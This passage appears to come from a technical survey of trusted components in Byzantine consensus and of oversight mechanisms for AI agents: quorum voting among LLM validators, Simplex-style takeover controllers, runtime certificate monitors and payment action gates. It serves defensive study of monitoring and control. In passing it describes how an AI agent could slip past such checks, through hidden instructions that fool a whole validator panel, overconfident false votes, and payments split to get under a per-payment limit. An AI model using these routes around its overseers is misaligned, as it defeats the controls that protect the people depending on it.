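Hybster, a later protocol, prevents the conflicting certificate from being created. A fixed rule derives each statement's identifier from its sender, its position in the sequence, the protocol phase and the current "view" (the period during which one replica leads). The trusted component uses each identifier at most once. A follower can then accept a valid statement immediately, without looking at any others, because the leader cannot have obtained a second one for the same position. The trusted component has to apply these rules, which makes it somewhat more complex.

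Followers also need to know in advance which counter to expect. A leader that can create new counters whenever it likes could bind the first value of one counter to a payment to Smith and send that to B, then bind the first value of another to a payment to Jones and send that to C. Both counters would have worked correctly. Bessani and colleagues found no rule against this in the published descriptions of two protocols called FlexiTrust, but they do not claim to have proved the protocols unsafe.

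The trusted part has shrunk over time. The TTCB, the first component to reduce the number of replicas to 2*f* + 1, needed its own network between machines. Attested append-only memory (A2M, 2007) instead used a trusted log on each machine. Software can add entries to this log but cannot change past ones. TrInc (2009) cut the log down to a counter and a key, much like the USIG.

### The dispute over what counters are worth

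In *Dissecting BFT Consensus*, Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues (2023) argued that protocols with 2*f* + 1 replicas and trusted components have three serious weaknesses. They recommended returning to 3*f* + 1 replicas and using the trusted components for speed, and proposed FlexiTrust to do this. Bessani and colleagues wrote their paper in reply. Several of them had designed MinBFT or Hybster, so they were defending their own work.

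Gupta and colleagues' first objection is that a client may never receive an answer. With three replicas, the faulty leader A and the correct replica B can commit a request while C receives nothing. If A then doesn't reply to the client, the client receives only one of the two replies it needs. Bessani and colleagues accept that this can happen, but point out that PBFT has the same problem when clients wait for more than *f* + 1 replies, as they do with one of its common optimisations. They propose that each replica that reaches a decision forward it to the others with proof. Gupta and colleagues expect this to reduce throughput significantly. Bessani and colleagues estimate that it adds 2% more messages per request for *f* = 10 and 5% for *f* = 30, if the replicas decide on requests in batches of 500. They estimate a larger increase in bandwidth with 256-byte requests, 10% for *f* = 10 and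 89% for *f* = 30, although a more compact form of proof would lower it.

The rollback criticism is more serious because it concerns safety. Many recent designs run the counter inside Intel's SGX, which can store the counter's encrypted state on disk but cannot guarantee that the copy it reads back is the newest. An attacker who controls the machine can save the state when the counter is at 46, let the leader sign one proposal as number 47, restore the old copy, and have it sign a different proposal as number 47. B and C then receive conflicting proposals with valid certificates and no gaps in the numbering, and the argument that 2*f* + 1 replicas are enough fails.

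Bessani and colleagues answer that Hybster never writes its counter or key to disk. An attacker can stop the component and start a fresh copy, but without the key the copy cannot sign anything, so the failure is equivalent to a crash for the other replicas. If this happens to more than *f* replicas, the service stops, but the replicas do not diverge. For planned restarts, an administrator would export the state, check the new copy by attestation and reinstall the state there. This defends Hybster's safety, but it makes the administrator's procedure part of the trusted computing base, since reinstalling an old export would also turn the counter back. A power failure that hits more than *f* machines would leave the service down until someone set it up again.

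A counter in a TPM survives a restart, but TPMs are too slow for frequent updates. Replicas can compensate by signing many requests at once, though each request then waits longer. Other designs store the latest counter value on outside machines, which means trusting those machines. Physical attacks on trusted execution environments are a separate threat to all the SGX designs.

The remaining criticism is that counters force replicas to work in sequence, because the trusted component must number every outgoing message. Bessani and colleagues reply that a leader can send its next proposal before the replicas have finished with the last one. Hybster goes further by splitting requests into streams, each with its own trusted component, and merging the results in a fixed order. Bessani and colleagues concede that most counter-based protocols require messages to be signed in order, which they attribute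 to the choice to keep the component's memory as small as possible.

They also compare the work that each approach requires when nothing goes wrong. Flexi-BFT is one of the two FlexiTrust protocols.

| | PBFT | Flexi-BFT | MinBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | 2*f* + 1 |
| Messages the leader handles | about 6*f* | about 3*f* | about 2*f* |
| Signatures the busiest replica makes or checks | 1 + 2*f* | 1 + 2*f* | 1 + *f* |
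| Successive uses of the trusted component per decision | 0 | 1 | 2 |

By these counts, MinBFT is more efficient unless access to the trusted component is slow. Gupta and colleagues had measured greater efficiency per transaction with 3*f* + 1 replicas, which Bessani and colleagues attribute to the implementations and workloads they chose. That may well be right, but the reply relies on operation counts and includes no new measurements. Both sides in effect agree that using fewer replicas is safe only if the counter cannot be rolled back, and that an off-the-shelf component may not ensure this.

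### When the replicas are language-model agents

All of this still holds if the replicas run an ordinary program that serves agents, such as a permissions ledger or a checker that compares numbers. The difficulty arises when the replicas are themselves agents and their vote is meant to produce a reliable judgement.

A trusted counter would still help expose an agent that tells the payment system it has approved an invoice and tells the audit log it has refused it, because the agent would leave signed evidence of the contradiction. But if the agent approves a fraudulent invoice and tells both systems so, the counter certifies the same mistake for everyone. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fixes a database connection by opening the database to the whole internet. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to issue it, so a consensus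 protocol would copy it to every replica.

Byzantine protocols also assume that correct replicas produce identical results, so they can compare short hashes. But two competent agents may word the same answer differently or choose different plans that would both work. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) handles this by grouping answers by similarity of meaning and choosing the largest group. The grouping program, which relies on a learned model, then becomes part of the trusted computing base. A simpler option is to have the agents vote only on whether to allow an action that one of them has already specified exactly.

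If a single trusted gate collects these votes, equivocation is no longer a concern, because nobody else receives them. The gate can outvote *f* wrong answers with 2*f* + 1 voters and no counters, so the scheme's reliability depends on whether it is realistic to assume that at most *f* voters will be wrong.

### Correlated errors

Patel and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent software, calculate what voting achieves when errors are independent. If each of five agents errs 5% of the time, the chance that at least three of them err together is

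10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%,

which they give as 0.11%. With thirteen agents it would be about one in a million. They justify independence by the use of different random seeds and sampling settings, and they also analyse what happens when the assumption is relaxed.

Changing the seed is more likely to change the wording of an answer than to correct a false belief or a misreading that the model acquired in training. Suppose all the agents succeed or fail together in one case out of five, and their errors are independent in the other four. Each agent still errs 5% of the time, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.2. The chance of a wrong majority among five agents is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.12%, or about 1.1%, roughly nine times the 0.12% for fully independent errors. Going from five agents to thirteen only lowers it to 1.0%, because adding voters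 doesn't reduce the errors they share.

The assumption that at most two of the five agents are wrong holds 99.9% of the time in the independent case and 98.9% in the correlated one. This percentage, called the assumption's coverage, may be far lower against an attacker. A hidden instruction that fools one copy of a model is likely to fool the others, and the attacker can use it every time.

Patel and colleagues also assume that agents that err tend to give different wrong answers, so that the errors do not add up to a majority. They cap the chance that all the erring agents give the same answer at 1/(|𝒴| − 1), where |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. With only two possible answers, such as approve or refuse, all wrong votes are the same, so the cap equals 1 and the assumption gives no protection.

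In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, Metere (2026) reports a test that shows how strong the effect can be. Sixteen agents, all using the same 8-billion-parameter model, each had to run a physics simulation at a different temperature. When the instructions gave the simulation parameters in prose, 12 of the 16 left out the same command option and ran the simulation with its default settings. The agents were not voting, but if they had been replicas with one task, the majority would have been wrong. After Metere put the exact command in the instructions, with short file paths, 15 of the 16 ran at the right temperature. The agents' errors depended on their shared prompt, and adding more agents would not have removed that dependence.

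Engineers of ordinary replicated systems also worry about shared faults, and some guard against them by writing several versions of the software in different languages. This is expensive for a whole replica. *Hard Shell, Reliable Core* (Lawniczak and Distler, 2025) presents ShellFT, a framework that reduces the cost by splitting the protocol into small steps and running each on its own cluster of replicas. The designer chooses which steps need protection from Byzantine faults, such as those that handle messages from the internet, and diversifies only these. The other steps run on separate machines and only need to survive crashes. Lawniczak and Distler report that this lowers the cost of diversification by more than 70%. The method suits protocol steps with an exact specification, which programmers can implement twice. It is harder to apply to an AI model, because nobody can write a second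 version to the same specification, and models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

### Confidence scores and leaderless coordination

Instead of taking a simple majority, CP-WBFT gives more weight to agents that report more confidence in their answers. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested it with seven agents: four using a strong model, two using a weak one, and one adversary that always gave a wrong answer with 100% confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the average accuracy of the seven fell from 69.0% before they exchanged answers to 14.3% afterwards. On 100 mathematics problems, it fell from 52.7% to 42.3%. Even the agents using the strong model gave up correct answers after the exchange.

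Lee and colleagues propose a leaderless alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent writes an answer, scores it between 0 and 1, and sends only the answer to its neighbours. It scores the answers it receives the same way and discards up to *F* of those that score lower than its own, starting with the worst. It then revises its answer using the rest, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Because agents don't share their scores, an adversary can no longer gain influence by claiming to be certain. The protocol also has no leader to corrupt, so it avoids the repeated elections that a protocol with a leader may need if several faulty agents lead in turn.

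The method comes with a proof for networks in which no agent has more than *F* unreliable neighbours and the connections are dense enough to meet a precise condition called (*F* + 1)-robustness. In such a network, every agent keeps at least one answer after filtering, and no answer it keeps scores lower than the lowest-scoring reliable agent's answer. In the tests, average accuracy stayed at 69.5% on the commonsense questions and rose from 53.7% to 54.1% on the mathematics problems, so the adversary did almost no damage, but the exchange brought little improvement.

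The proof concerns scores produced by the same models that wrote the answers. If an error leads an agent to choose a wrong answer, the agent will probably also give that answer a high score when a neighbour sends it. The experiments used questions with known answers and one adversary among seven agents. They show that a group can resist one agent that gives false answers with too much confidence, but they do not test a fault that affects most of the group. With seven agents and *T* rounds, the method takes 7(1 + 2*T*) model calls, or 49 for three rounds.

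### A panel of different models

Semantic Quorum Assurance starts from the problem of correlated errors. An agent that wants to change a cloud system submits a signed record of what it observed and a contract listing the exact changes and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. A control program rates the possible harm from 0 to 1. The base score *R*₀ is the largest of three numbers: the share of the system affected multiplied by the privileges required, the irreversibility of the change, and the sensitivity of the data. The last two are scaled by settings the operator chooses. Missing information, *U*, raises the score to 1 − (1 − *R*₀)(1 − *ηU*), where *η* is another setting. For example, a base score of 0.6 with *ηU* = 0.5 becomes 0.8.

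In the tests, the score determined whether two, four or seven agents, called validators, reviewed the change. The validators use different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each runs in a sandbox without network access and cannot change anything. It signs its vote together with a hash of the contract and the current epoch, a number that increases with every change to the system. The control program gives each vote a confidence value based on the validator's record, so a validator cannot set its own.

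The change goes ahead if it meets three conditions. The sum of weight times confidence over the approving votes must reach a threshold that rises with the possible harm. No validator in a critical role may have vetoed the change with high confidence. The estimated correlation between any two validators must stay below a limit that falls as the possible harm rises. A separate execution gate repeats the selection of validators and checks the signatures and the epoch before it applies the change. Like a trusted counter, the epoch stops anyone from reusing an old approval.

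He and Yu tested a software prototype on synthetic scenarios, with 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes that they had not used for calibration, each run five times. A single agent reviewing its own proposal approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes. A quorum of identical models did no better, approving 21.0%, though the comparison may be a little unfair because its members all used a compact model. The diverse panel approved 0.3%, or about two trials in 600, and rejected 3.1% of the safe changes. Its median time was 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on its size. Removing the diversity requirement raised unsafe approvals to 6.9%. Giving all the validators the same generic role raised them to 14.8%, so different instructions seem to have mattered as much as different models.

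They also simulated different levels of correlation between the validators' errors. The table gives the share of unsafe changes that each kind of quorum approved.

| Correlation | Identical models | Diverse panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.75 | 18.8% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 21.0% | 8.4% |

The identical models' actual result of 21.0% matches the simulated result for complete correlation. The diverse panel performs well until the correlation gets high, but the 0.3% figure depends on the quality of the scenarios, which He and Yu generated from templates and whose labels they checked themselves. A real operator would also have to estimate the correlations from past errors, which may be of little use in predicting the effect of a new kind of attack. All the validators have to read the proposal and its supporting record, so an attacker can hide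 instructions there that reach the whole panel at once.

The proof by He and Yu shows only that no change takes effect without the required signatures from the selected validators. It assumes that every change passes through the gate and that the control program's keys are safe. That program also collects the information the validators see, so the trusted computing base is much larger than a counter. The gate can run in a trusted execution environment, but the design does not require it.

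### Consensus and a hardware key on a supercomputer

Metere's runtime for agents that launch simulations on supercomputers, published in October 2026, combines Byzantine consensus with a hardware anchor. Its coordinators, which are ordinary deterministic programs, agree on which processes currently have permission to run, and the agents do not vote on their answers.

Every process regularly sends a signed message, called a heartbeat, that reports whether the machine's hardware device has detected tampering. The device holds the signing key and does not release it. If the report is clean, the coordinators grant a short lease. A supervisor program running alongside the process pauses it when the lease expires, and kills it if the device reports tampering. The coordinators vote only on facts that a signature can establish, so correct coordinators should agree exactly.

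Metere considered using trusted hardware to reduce the number of coordinators needed to 2*f* + 1, as MinBFT does, but decided against it. Two quorums would then share only one coordinator, so if the record split, the evidence would identify at most one culprit. Rolling back a single trusted component would also be enough to break safety. The runtime therefore uses larger quorums, such as three out of four, and relies on the hardware only to protect keys. Each coordinator keeps a file of what it has signed so that it won't contradict itself after a restart. An attacker who restores an old copy of that file can make the coordinator sign two conflicting decisions, but the two signatures are then evidence for expelling it.

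Metere, whose company makes the device, ran twelve scenarios (eleven attacks and a baseline) on a simulation with 16 processes, all of which signed with one physical device. When two of the four coordinators signed conflicting decisions, the others expelled both and the record did not split. When two did not cooperate, no quorum was possible and all 16 processes paused. In another test, Metere detached the device from the machine. The first process died after 293 milliseconds, and about 13 seconds later the coordinators had expelled all 16.

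These tests all ran on one computer, and the ones with AI agents used keys stored in software. In the final run of the agent test, the one with the exact command, ten of the 16 agents reported a result, and five of those results matched the agent's own simulation log to within 1%. Some of the others reported a sum instead of an average. All 16 agents held valid leases throughout the run.

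## Timed takeover by a simple safe controller

A supervisor program can safely pause a physics simulation at any moment, but a car keeps moving when its driving software is paused, so another controller has to start steering and braking early enough. The standard design for this takeover is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues proposed in 1994 for testing new control software on dangerous equipment. Others have since used it to contain neural networks.

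### The three parts and the switching rule

A Simplex system has two controllers and a decision module that connects one of them to the motors. The advanced controller, here the AI agent, does the work well, but nobody has verified it. The fallback controller is simple and has verified safe behaviour, such as braking to a halt. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, repeat a comparison with a driving instructor's car that has a second set of brakes. The student can drive as long as the instructor can still prevent an accident. A decision module that always chose the fallback would be safe, but the agent would never do anything.

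To state the switching rule exactly, call a state recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, can keep the system safe from then on. For a car on a straight road, the state is its position and speed. It isn't enough for the current state to be recoverable, because the car keeps moving while the decision module works. Suppose the module reads the sensors every *T* seconds, needs up to *c* seconds to reach a verdict, and needs up to *s* seconds to give the fallback control of the motors. If it approves the current reading, its next chance to intervene comes with the next reading, and the fallback may not be in control until *T* + *c* + *s* seconds after the current one. The rule is therefore:

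The agent may keep control only if every state the system could reach within *T* + *c* + *s* seconds, whatever the agent commands, is recoverable. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately.

A braking car shows how much the delay matters. If the car travels at speed *v*, the takeover takes time *t*, and the brakes slow the car at a rate *a*, the distance it needs is

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*).

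At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with braking of 6 m/s², the second term, the braking distance, is 33.3 metres. The total is 35.3 metres with a takeover delay of 0.1 seconds and 43.3 metres with a delay of 0.5 seconds. If the designer allowed for 0.1 seconds and the takeover actually took 0.5, the car would reach the obstacle at 9.8 metres per second, or about 35 km/h.

The formula assumes the car holds its speed during the delay, but an untrusted agent might accelerate. Accelerating at 3 m/s² for half a second raises the total distance to 48.9 metres, so the rule has to cover any command the agent might give.

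If the delay has no upper bound, no distance is enough. A gap of 100 metres, for example, allows for a delay of 3.3 seconds, and a slow enough takeover will exceed that. The agent's response time doesn't appear in the formula, as long as the decision module never waits for the agent. The agent can therefore be arbitrarily slow and erratic, but the decision module, the fallback and the path to the brakes must all be timely. The Timely Computing Base already had a trusted timer that could switch off a heater after a missed deadline. Simplex adds a check on the physical state, so it can also catch an agent that sends bad commands on time.

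### A neural network and its monitor on one chip

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two such systems around neural networks and described them first in a September 2025 preprint, then in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026). Each system runs on a single multicore AMD chip. A hypervisor called CLARE, which runs directly on the hardware and divides it among virtual machines, creates two separate domains. The "rich" domain runs Linux and the neural network. The "safe" domain runs the decision module and the fallback, and only this domain can reach the motors. The two domains exchange messages through shared memory with a bounded delay. CLARE also reserves parts of the cache and memory bandwidth for each domain, so that a heavy workload in one has less effect on the other.

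The first system balances a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm and falls over unless the motor keeps correcting it. The neural network has only 769 parameters. The state *x* consists of two angles and their rates of change. The fallback is a conventional linear controller. Nesti and colleagues used a model of the pendulum to find an ellipsoid of states from which this controller can bring the rod upright again. The ellipsoid contains the states for which *x*ᵀ*Px* is less than 1, where *P* is a fixed 4 × 4 matrix.

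The decision module runs every 2 milliseconds. It switches to the fallback when *x*ᵀ*Px* reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when the value drops below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. It also checks that the network's latest command is fresh, so it can respond if Linux misses a deadline. In one test, someone pushed the rod and the network's corrections made things worse. The module switched to the fallback, which steadied the rod, and then the network took over again.

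Nesti and colleagues timed the steps over 10,000 cycles. The last row gives the time to go from the safe domain through the neural network and back.

| Step | Shortest (µs) | Longest (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Send the state to the network | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Read the network's command | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Compute *x*ᵀ*Px* | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Choose the controller | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Round trip through the network | 288.6 | 3,975.7 |

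Even if the first five steps all took their longest observed time in the same cycle, they would need only about 13 microseconds. The round trip varied almost fourteenfold, and the slowest one left 24 microseconds of the 4-millisecond control period. A larger model would often miss this deadline, so the fallback would do more of the balancing. The observed times do not establish an upper bound.

The pendulum's decision module doesn't fully follow the switching rule, because it tests the current state without predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting at least one step ahead. They left this out because time and computing resources were limited, the ellipsoid is well inside the true set of recoverable states, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated states on the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the model's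 parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered every state they sampled, which supports the safety margin but doesn't prove that recovery is guaranteed.

The second system is a small rover that drives down a laboratory corridor using a camera and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The LiDAR delivers new data every 100 milliseconds, which sets the pace for both domains. The decision module defines three zones by distance from the nearest obstacle. It limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the next. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. Nesti and colleagues set these limits by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor.

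To test the zones, the researchers commanded the rover to drive towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. They also threw a cardboard box in front of it, which triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 metres per second. The rover wove and came close enough to the walls for the module to limit its speed, but it finished the course without an emergency stop.

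The side zones have a weaker justification. Nesti and colleagues made them smaller because the corridor is only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused constant false alarms. They argue that the smaller zones are enough because the network's output never exceeds 1 metre per second. But the untrusted part of the system sets that limit, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover did not hit a wall in that test, but the side zones, unlike the front one, were not tested at top speed.

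A good deal of software also has to work correctly. The pendulum's trusted computing base includes the hypervisor and its configuration, a small real-time operating system, the decision module, the fallback, the circuit that reads the sensors, and the tool that generated part of the code from a Simulink model. The rover's safe domain runs a stripped-down version of Ubuntu Linux, ready-made drivers for the LiDAR and motors, and ROS 2, a popular framework for robot software that Nesti and colleagues say sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse completely, and this is far too much software for that. The simulated attack only changed a number on the rich side and did not try to break through the hypervisor. Three of the authors have a financial stake in Accelerat, the company that makes CLARE.

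### Deadlines for the AI

Control can move from the AI to the fallback by handover or by takeover. In a handover, the component in charge passes control on, which may never happen if it is still working on an answer. In a takeover, a trusted component takes control when the time is up, whether or not the AI has finished. According to *Savvy* (Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, 2024), the KARYON project on cooperating vehicles used takeover. KARYON's design, published in 2013, placed a safety kernel with fixed rules in hardened hardware. Casimiro, one of the designers of the Timely Computing Base, was a member of KARYON, and the third author of *Savvy* is the same Veríssimo who worked on the wormholes model.

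Shoker and colleagues think that designs like KARYON discard too much of what the AI can offer, because they ignore it completely whenever it is late. Their architecture, Savvy, has a trusted supervisor that sets two deadlines for each manoeuvre. The AI modules must deliver a result within the *time to event*, and the whole manoeuvre must be complete within the *time to hazard* to keep the car safe. If the AI misses the first deadline, a static module with rules fixed at design time acts instead and must finish by the second. The gap between the deadlines must be long enough for it to do so.

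Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second detects something 60 metres ahead. It needs 33.3 metres to brake, so it must start braking within 1.33 seconds. If the switch takes 0.1 seconds, the time to event is about 1.2 seconds. Braking from the 1.33-second mark takes another 3.3 seconds, so the time to hazard is about 4.7 seconds.

The AI should give the best answer it can within its deadline. Shoker and colleagues propose neural networks that can stop early or skip layers to give a cruder answer sooner. In their example, it is better to identify an elephant as an obstacle in time to brake than to recognise it as an elephant too late. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her six seconds before the impact, and the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It took 4.7 seconds from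 the first detection to determine that braking was necessary, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 94 metres in that time. The car's emergency braking was also disabled, so faster classification alone might not have been enough.

Savvy's supervisor has to predict how long a network will take, and Shoker and colleagues say that in their experience this time is very predictable. Nesti and colleagues say that the usual software and hardware for neural networks make delays highly variable, and their measurements on the pendulum support this. Variable delays would affect how well the car drives more than how safe it is, because the static module acts at the deadline in either case. A wrong deadline would be more serious. Savvy allows a learned model to help estimate deadlines, and if the model estimates that five seconds are left when there are only three, the takeover will come too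 late. The 2024 paper describes the design and reports no experiments.

### When the monitor shares the agent's sensors

Being able to take over in time doesn't help if the decision module fails to detect the danger. The module applies the switching rule to an estimate of the state, and if that estimate comes from the same faulty perception the agent relies on, both will treat the road as clear. Shoker and colleagues describe a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing its path. By Tesla's account, the camera did not distinguish the white truck from the bright sky, and the radar filtered it out as an overhead road sign. The automatic emergency braking did not activate.

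The obvious remedy is to give the decision module its own sensor, preferably one whose data needs little interpretation. The rover's module uses LiDAR distances, which don't depend on a learned model to recognise anything. But the neural network steers using the same distances, so a LiDAR fault would give both wrong readings. Nesti and colleagues think the module would probably miss an obstacle only if the sensor malfunctioned or someone deliberately interfered with it. They recommend a separate monitor for sensor faults but did not build one.

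How the system combines its sensors also matters. According to Shoker and colleagues, the Tesla in a fatal 2016 crash in China could act only if its camera and radar agreed. Under such a rule, the car fails to brake if either sensor misses the obstacle, so two sensors are worse than one at triggering necessary braking. If either sensor alone could trigger the brakes, both would have to miss the obstacle for the car not to brake, but the car would also brake unnecessarily more often. The radar in the Florida car ignored overhead signs to avoid such false braking.

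*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, proposes that perception components report how uncertain they are and output an explicit "unknown" when they can't determine something. Large models would help build a description of the scene, and a Simplex layer would supervise the system as it runs. The decision module could then treat "unknown" as a reason to switch to the safe controller. This would help only when the perception component detects its own uncertainty, so the module still needs an independent source of information for cases where the component reports a wrong answer with high confidence.

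### Predicting every reachable state

The pendulum's ellipsoid requires a simple fallback and a fixed point of balance. A car among other moving cars has neither, so Musau and colleagues compute the dangerous states during the drive. Their test vehicle is a one-tenth-scale racing car. Every 50 milliseconds, the decision module computes everywhere the car could be during the next second if the advanced controller's latest command stayed the same. It represents these positions as a chain of boxes large enough to allow for model and measurement errors. If a box overlaps a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted path, the module switches to the fallback.

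Small time steps produce tighter boxes but take longer to compute. The algorithm starts with ten steps, then keeps halving the step length and recalculating for as long as it estimates it can finish within 25 milliseconds. This gives a rough answer early and uses any remaining time to remove false alarms. The fallback steers towards open space at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stops if an obstacle is less than half a metre away. The advanced controller regains control after 30 safe control periods (1.5 seconds).

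Musau and colleagues tried three advanced controllers in simulation. One follows the centre line of the track, one is a neural network that steers from camera images, and one heads for the widest gap. The table shows the number of runs out of 60 in which the car crashed, with five one-minute runs for each of 12 combinations of speed, traffic and obstacles.

| Advanced controller | Without takeover | With takeover |
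|---|---|---|
| Centre line | 34 | 0 |
| Neural network | 41 | 12 |
| Widest gap | 6 | 10 |

The takeover prevented every crash for the first controller and most crashes for the neural network. The widest-gap controller did worse with the takeover than without it. With the takeover, it crashed ten times, all at the lowest speed and in two settings where it had not crashed on its own. This may be because the fallback drives at up to 0.3 metres per second while the other cars drive at 0.5, so switching to it can leave a slow car in the way of faster ones.

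Musau and colleagues assumed their fallback was safe without verifying it. Their test also differs from the switching rule because it checks only that the current command is safe for one second, not that the fallback could recover afterwards. They chose one second because the car can stop in about that time at the speeds they used. This makes sense if the fallback brakes along the same path, but theirs may steer elsewhere.

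The timing is only approximately guaranteed because the decision module ran on ordinary Linux. The module exceeded its 25-millisecond budget in 2.6% to 2.8% of cases on a laptop and in at most 0.03% on the car's own computer. On the car's computer, the longest check in each run at 1 metre per second took 31.6 milliseconds on average, which is still within the 50-millisecond control period. These are again observed times, not guaranteed limits.

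Allowing for more uncertainty in the model and in perception makes the module more cautious, which can leave the agent with little control. With an exact model and exact position data, the neural network drove about 80% of the time. When Musau and colleagues allowed the model's parameters to be wrong by up to 25%, this fell to 56%. With an allowance of 45% and a position estimated from sensors, the boxes became so large that the network drove only 1.6% of the time.

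### Checking a neural certificate during operation

A barrier function makes it possible to prove a system safe without predicting each path in detail. It assigns every state *x* a number *B*(*x*), which must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever *B* is zero or more, its rate of change must also be at least −α(*B*), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer *B* gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so a system that starts with *B* at zero or above never reaches an unsafe state.

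Engineers now often train a neural network, called a neural certificate, to serve as *B*. They then have to verify that it meets these conditions everywhere, which quickly becomes impractical. With a grid of 100 points in each direction, a state with six numbers requires checking a trillion points, while a single path through the same space requires only about 100. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore proposes a monitor that checks the certificate during operation, and only in the region the system could reach soon. The monitor needs limits on the commands the controller can give, but not access to the controller itself.

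They also prove how far ahead the monitor must look. Suppose it observes the system every *ε* seconds and finishes each check before the next observation, and the fail-safe needs *h* seconds to bring the system to safety. Each check must then cover the next 2*ε* + *h* seconds, because the current verdict may take up to *ε* seconds, the next may arrive up to *ε* seconds later, and the fail-safe still needs *h* seconds after that. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a fail-safe that needs one second, the monitor must look 1.2 seconds ahead. This is the same switching rule as before, with *ε* as both the interval between readings and the longest time for a verdict.

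Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite. A conventional verification tool took 50 seconds to verify the smallest certificate, which had two layers of eight neurons, and 253 seconds to verify one with four layers of eight. It did not finish within two hours on a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons. The satellite's control interval was 100 milliseconds, and the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

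For the certificate that the conventional tool could not finish checking, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 164 with a 20-second one. A flawed certificate can thus be good enough for part of the space, where the monitor can permit operation.

The guarantee requires every check to finish on time, but the 16 milliseconds is an average. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks may take longer near the boundary where *B* is zero, because the monitor has to examine more of the network. A late result would also do the most harm there. They acknowledge that a fail-safe may not react in time if the system is already close to leaving the safe region. Their monitor can trigger a fail-safe, but a working one has to be designed separately.

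### When there is no safe state

Every version of the rule assumes that some states are recoverable. A slow rover in an empty corridor can almost always stop and wait for a person. The pendulum can't stay upright on its own, so its fallback must keep balancing it. An aircraft's fallback might fly level and circle, but it would have to land before the fuel ran out.

Braking is not always safe, even for a car. Shoker and colleagues cite a 2022 incident in San Francisco in which a driverless Cruise car turned left in front of an oncoming Toyota and braked hard in the intersection. Cruise said the software had to choose between braking hard and a collision, before the other car suddenly changed direction. Musau and colleagues discuss what roboticists call inevitable collision states, from which every manoeuvre ends in a crash. If another driver swerves suddenly enough, a car can enter such a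 state even when it is being driven correctly. Guaranteeing that a car never enters one would require predicting its surroundings indefinitely. Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining crashes in later tests by looking much further ahead, but the fallback then drove far more of the time.

Stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave some records in both places and others in neither. For agents that work through software, it is also hard to calculate which states are recoverable, because no equations describe a company's file server and its users the way four numbers and some well-known equations describe the pendulum.

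Sometimes the designer can create a safe state. For example, many databases can group a series of changes into one transaction, and if the fallback cancels it, the database restores the earlier records. No fallback can cancel an email or a payment that has already gone out, so the checker has to approve or refuse it beforehand.

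## Gates that approve or refuse an agent's actions

An action gate is a checker that must approve each action an agent proposes before the action takes effect. It applies Anderson's reference monitor to the agent's tool calls. It suits actions that can wait a moment for a decision, such as payments.

### From a proposal to a signed order

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers up to 1,000 euros a day. The payment service accepts only orders with a valid signature, and only the gate holds the signing key. Each payment goes through five steps.

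1. The agent proposes a payment, which may take the form of a structured request, a line of code or a sentence.
2. The gate puts the proposal into a standard form with fixed fields for the payee's account number, the amount in cents, the currency and a fresh order number. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the gate refuses instead of guessing.
3. The gate compares the form with its policy and with its stored state, here the total it has already approved today.
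4. If the payment complies, the gate adds the amount to the total and signs the form. Otherwise it returns a refusal with a reason, and the agent can propose something else.
5. The payment service verifies the signature, checks that the order number is new, and pays exactly what is on the form.

The signature covers the whole form, so the agent cannot get approval for one payee and then substitute another. The order number prevents the agent from using one approval twice.

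Now the agent asks for three payments of 400 euros. The table compares a policy that limits each payment to 500 euros with one that limits the day's total to 1,000.

| Request | Approved so far | Limit of 500 per payment | Limit of 1,000 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 400 euros | 0 | Allow | Allow |
| Second 400 euros | 400 | Allow | Allow |
| Third 400 euros | 800 | Allow | Refuse |

The per-payment limit lets 1,200 euros go out. An agent can get around any such limit by splitting a large sum into smaller payments, and it may do so unintentionally if three invoices arrive on the same day. The daily limit works because the gate stores information between payments, though only a number and a date.

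### Where the total and the key must lie

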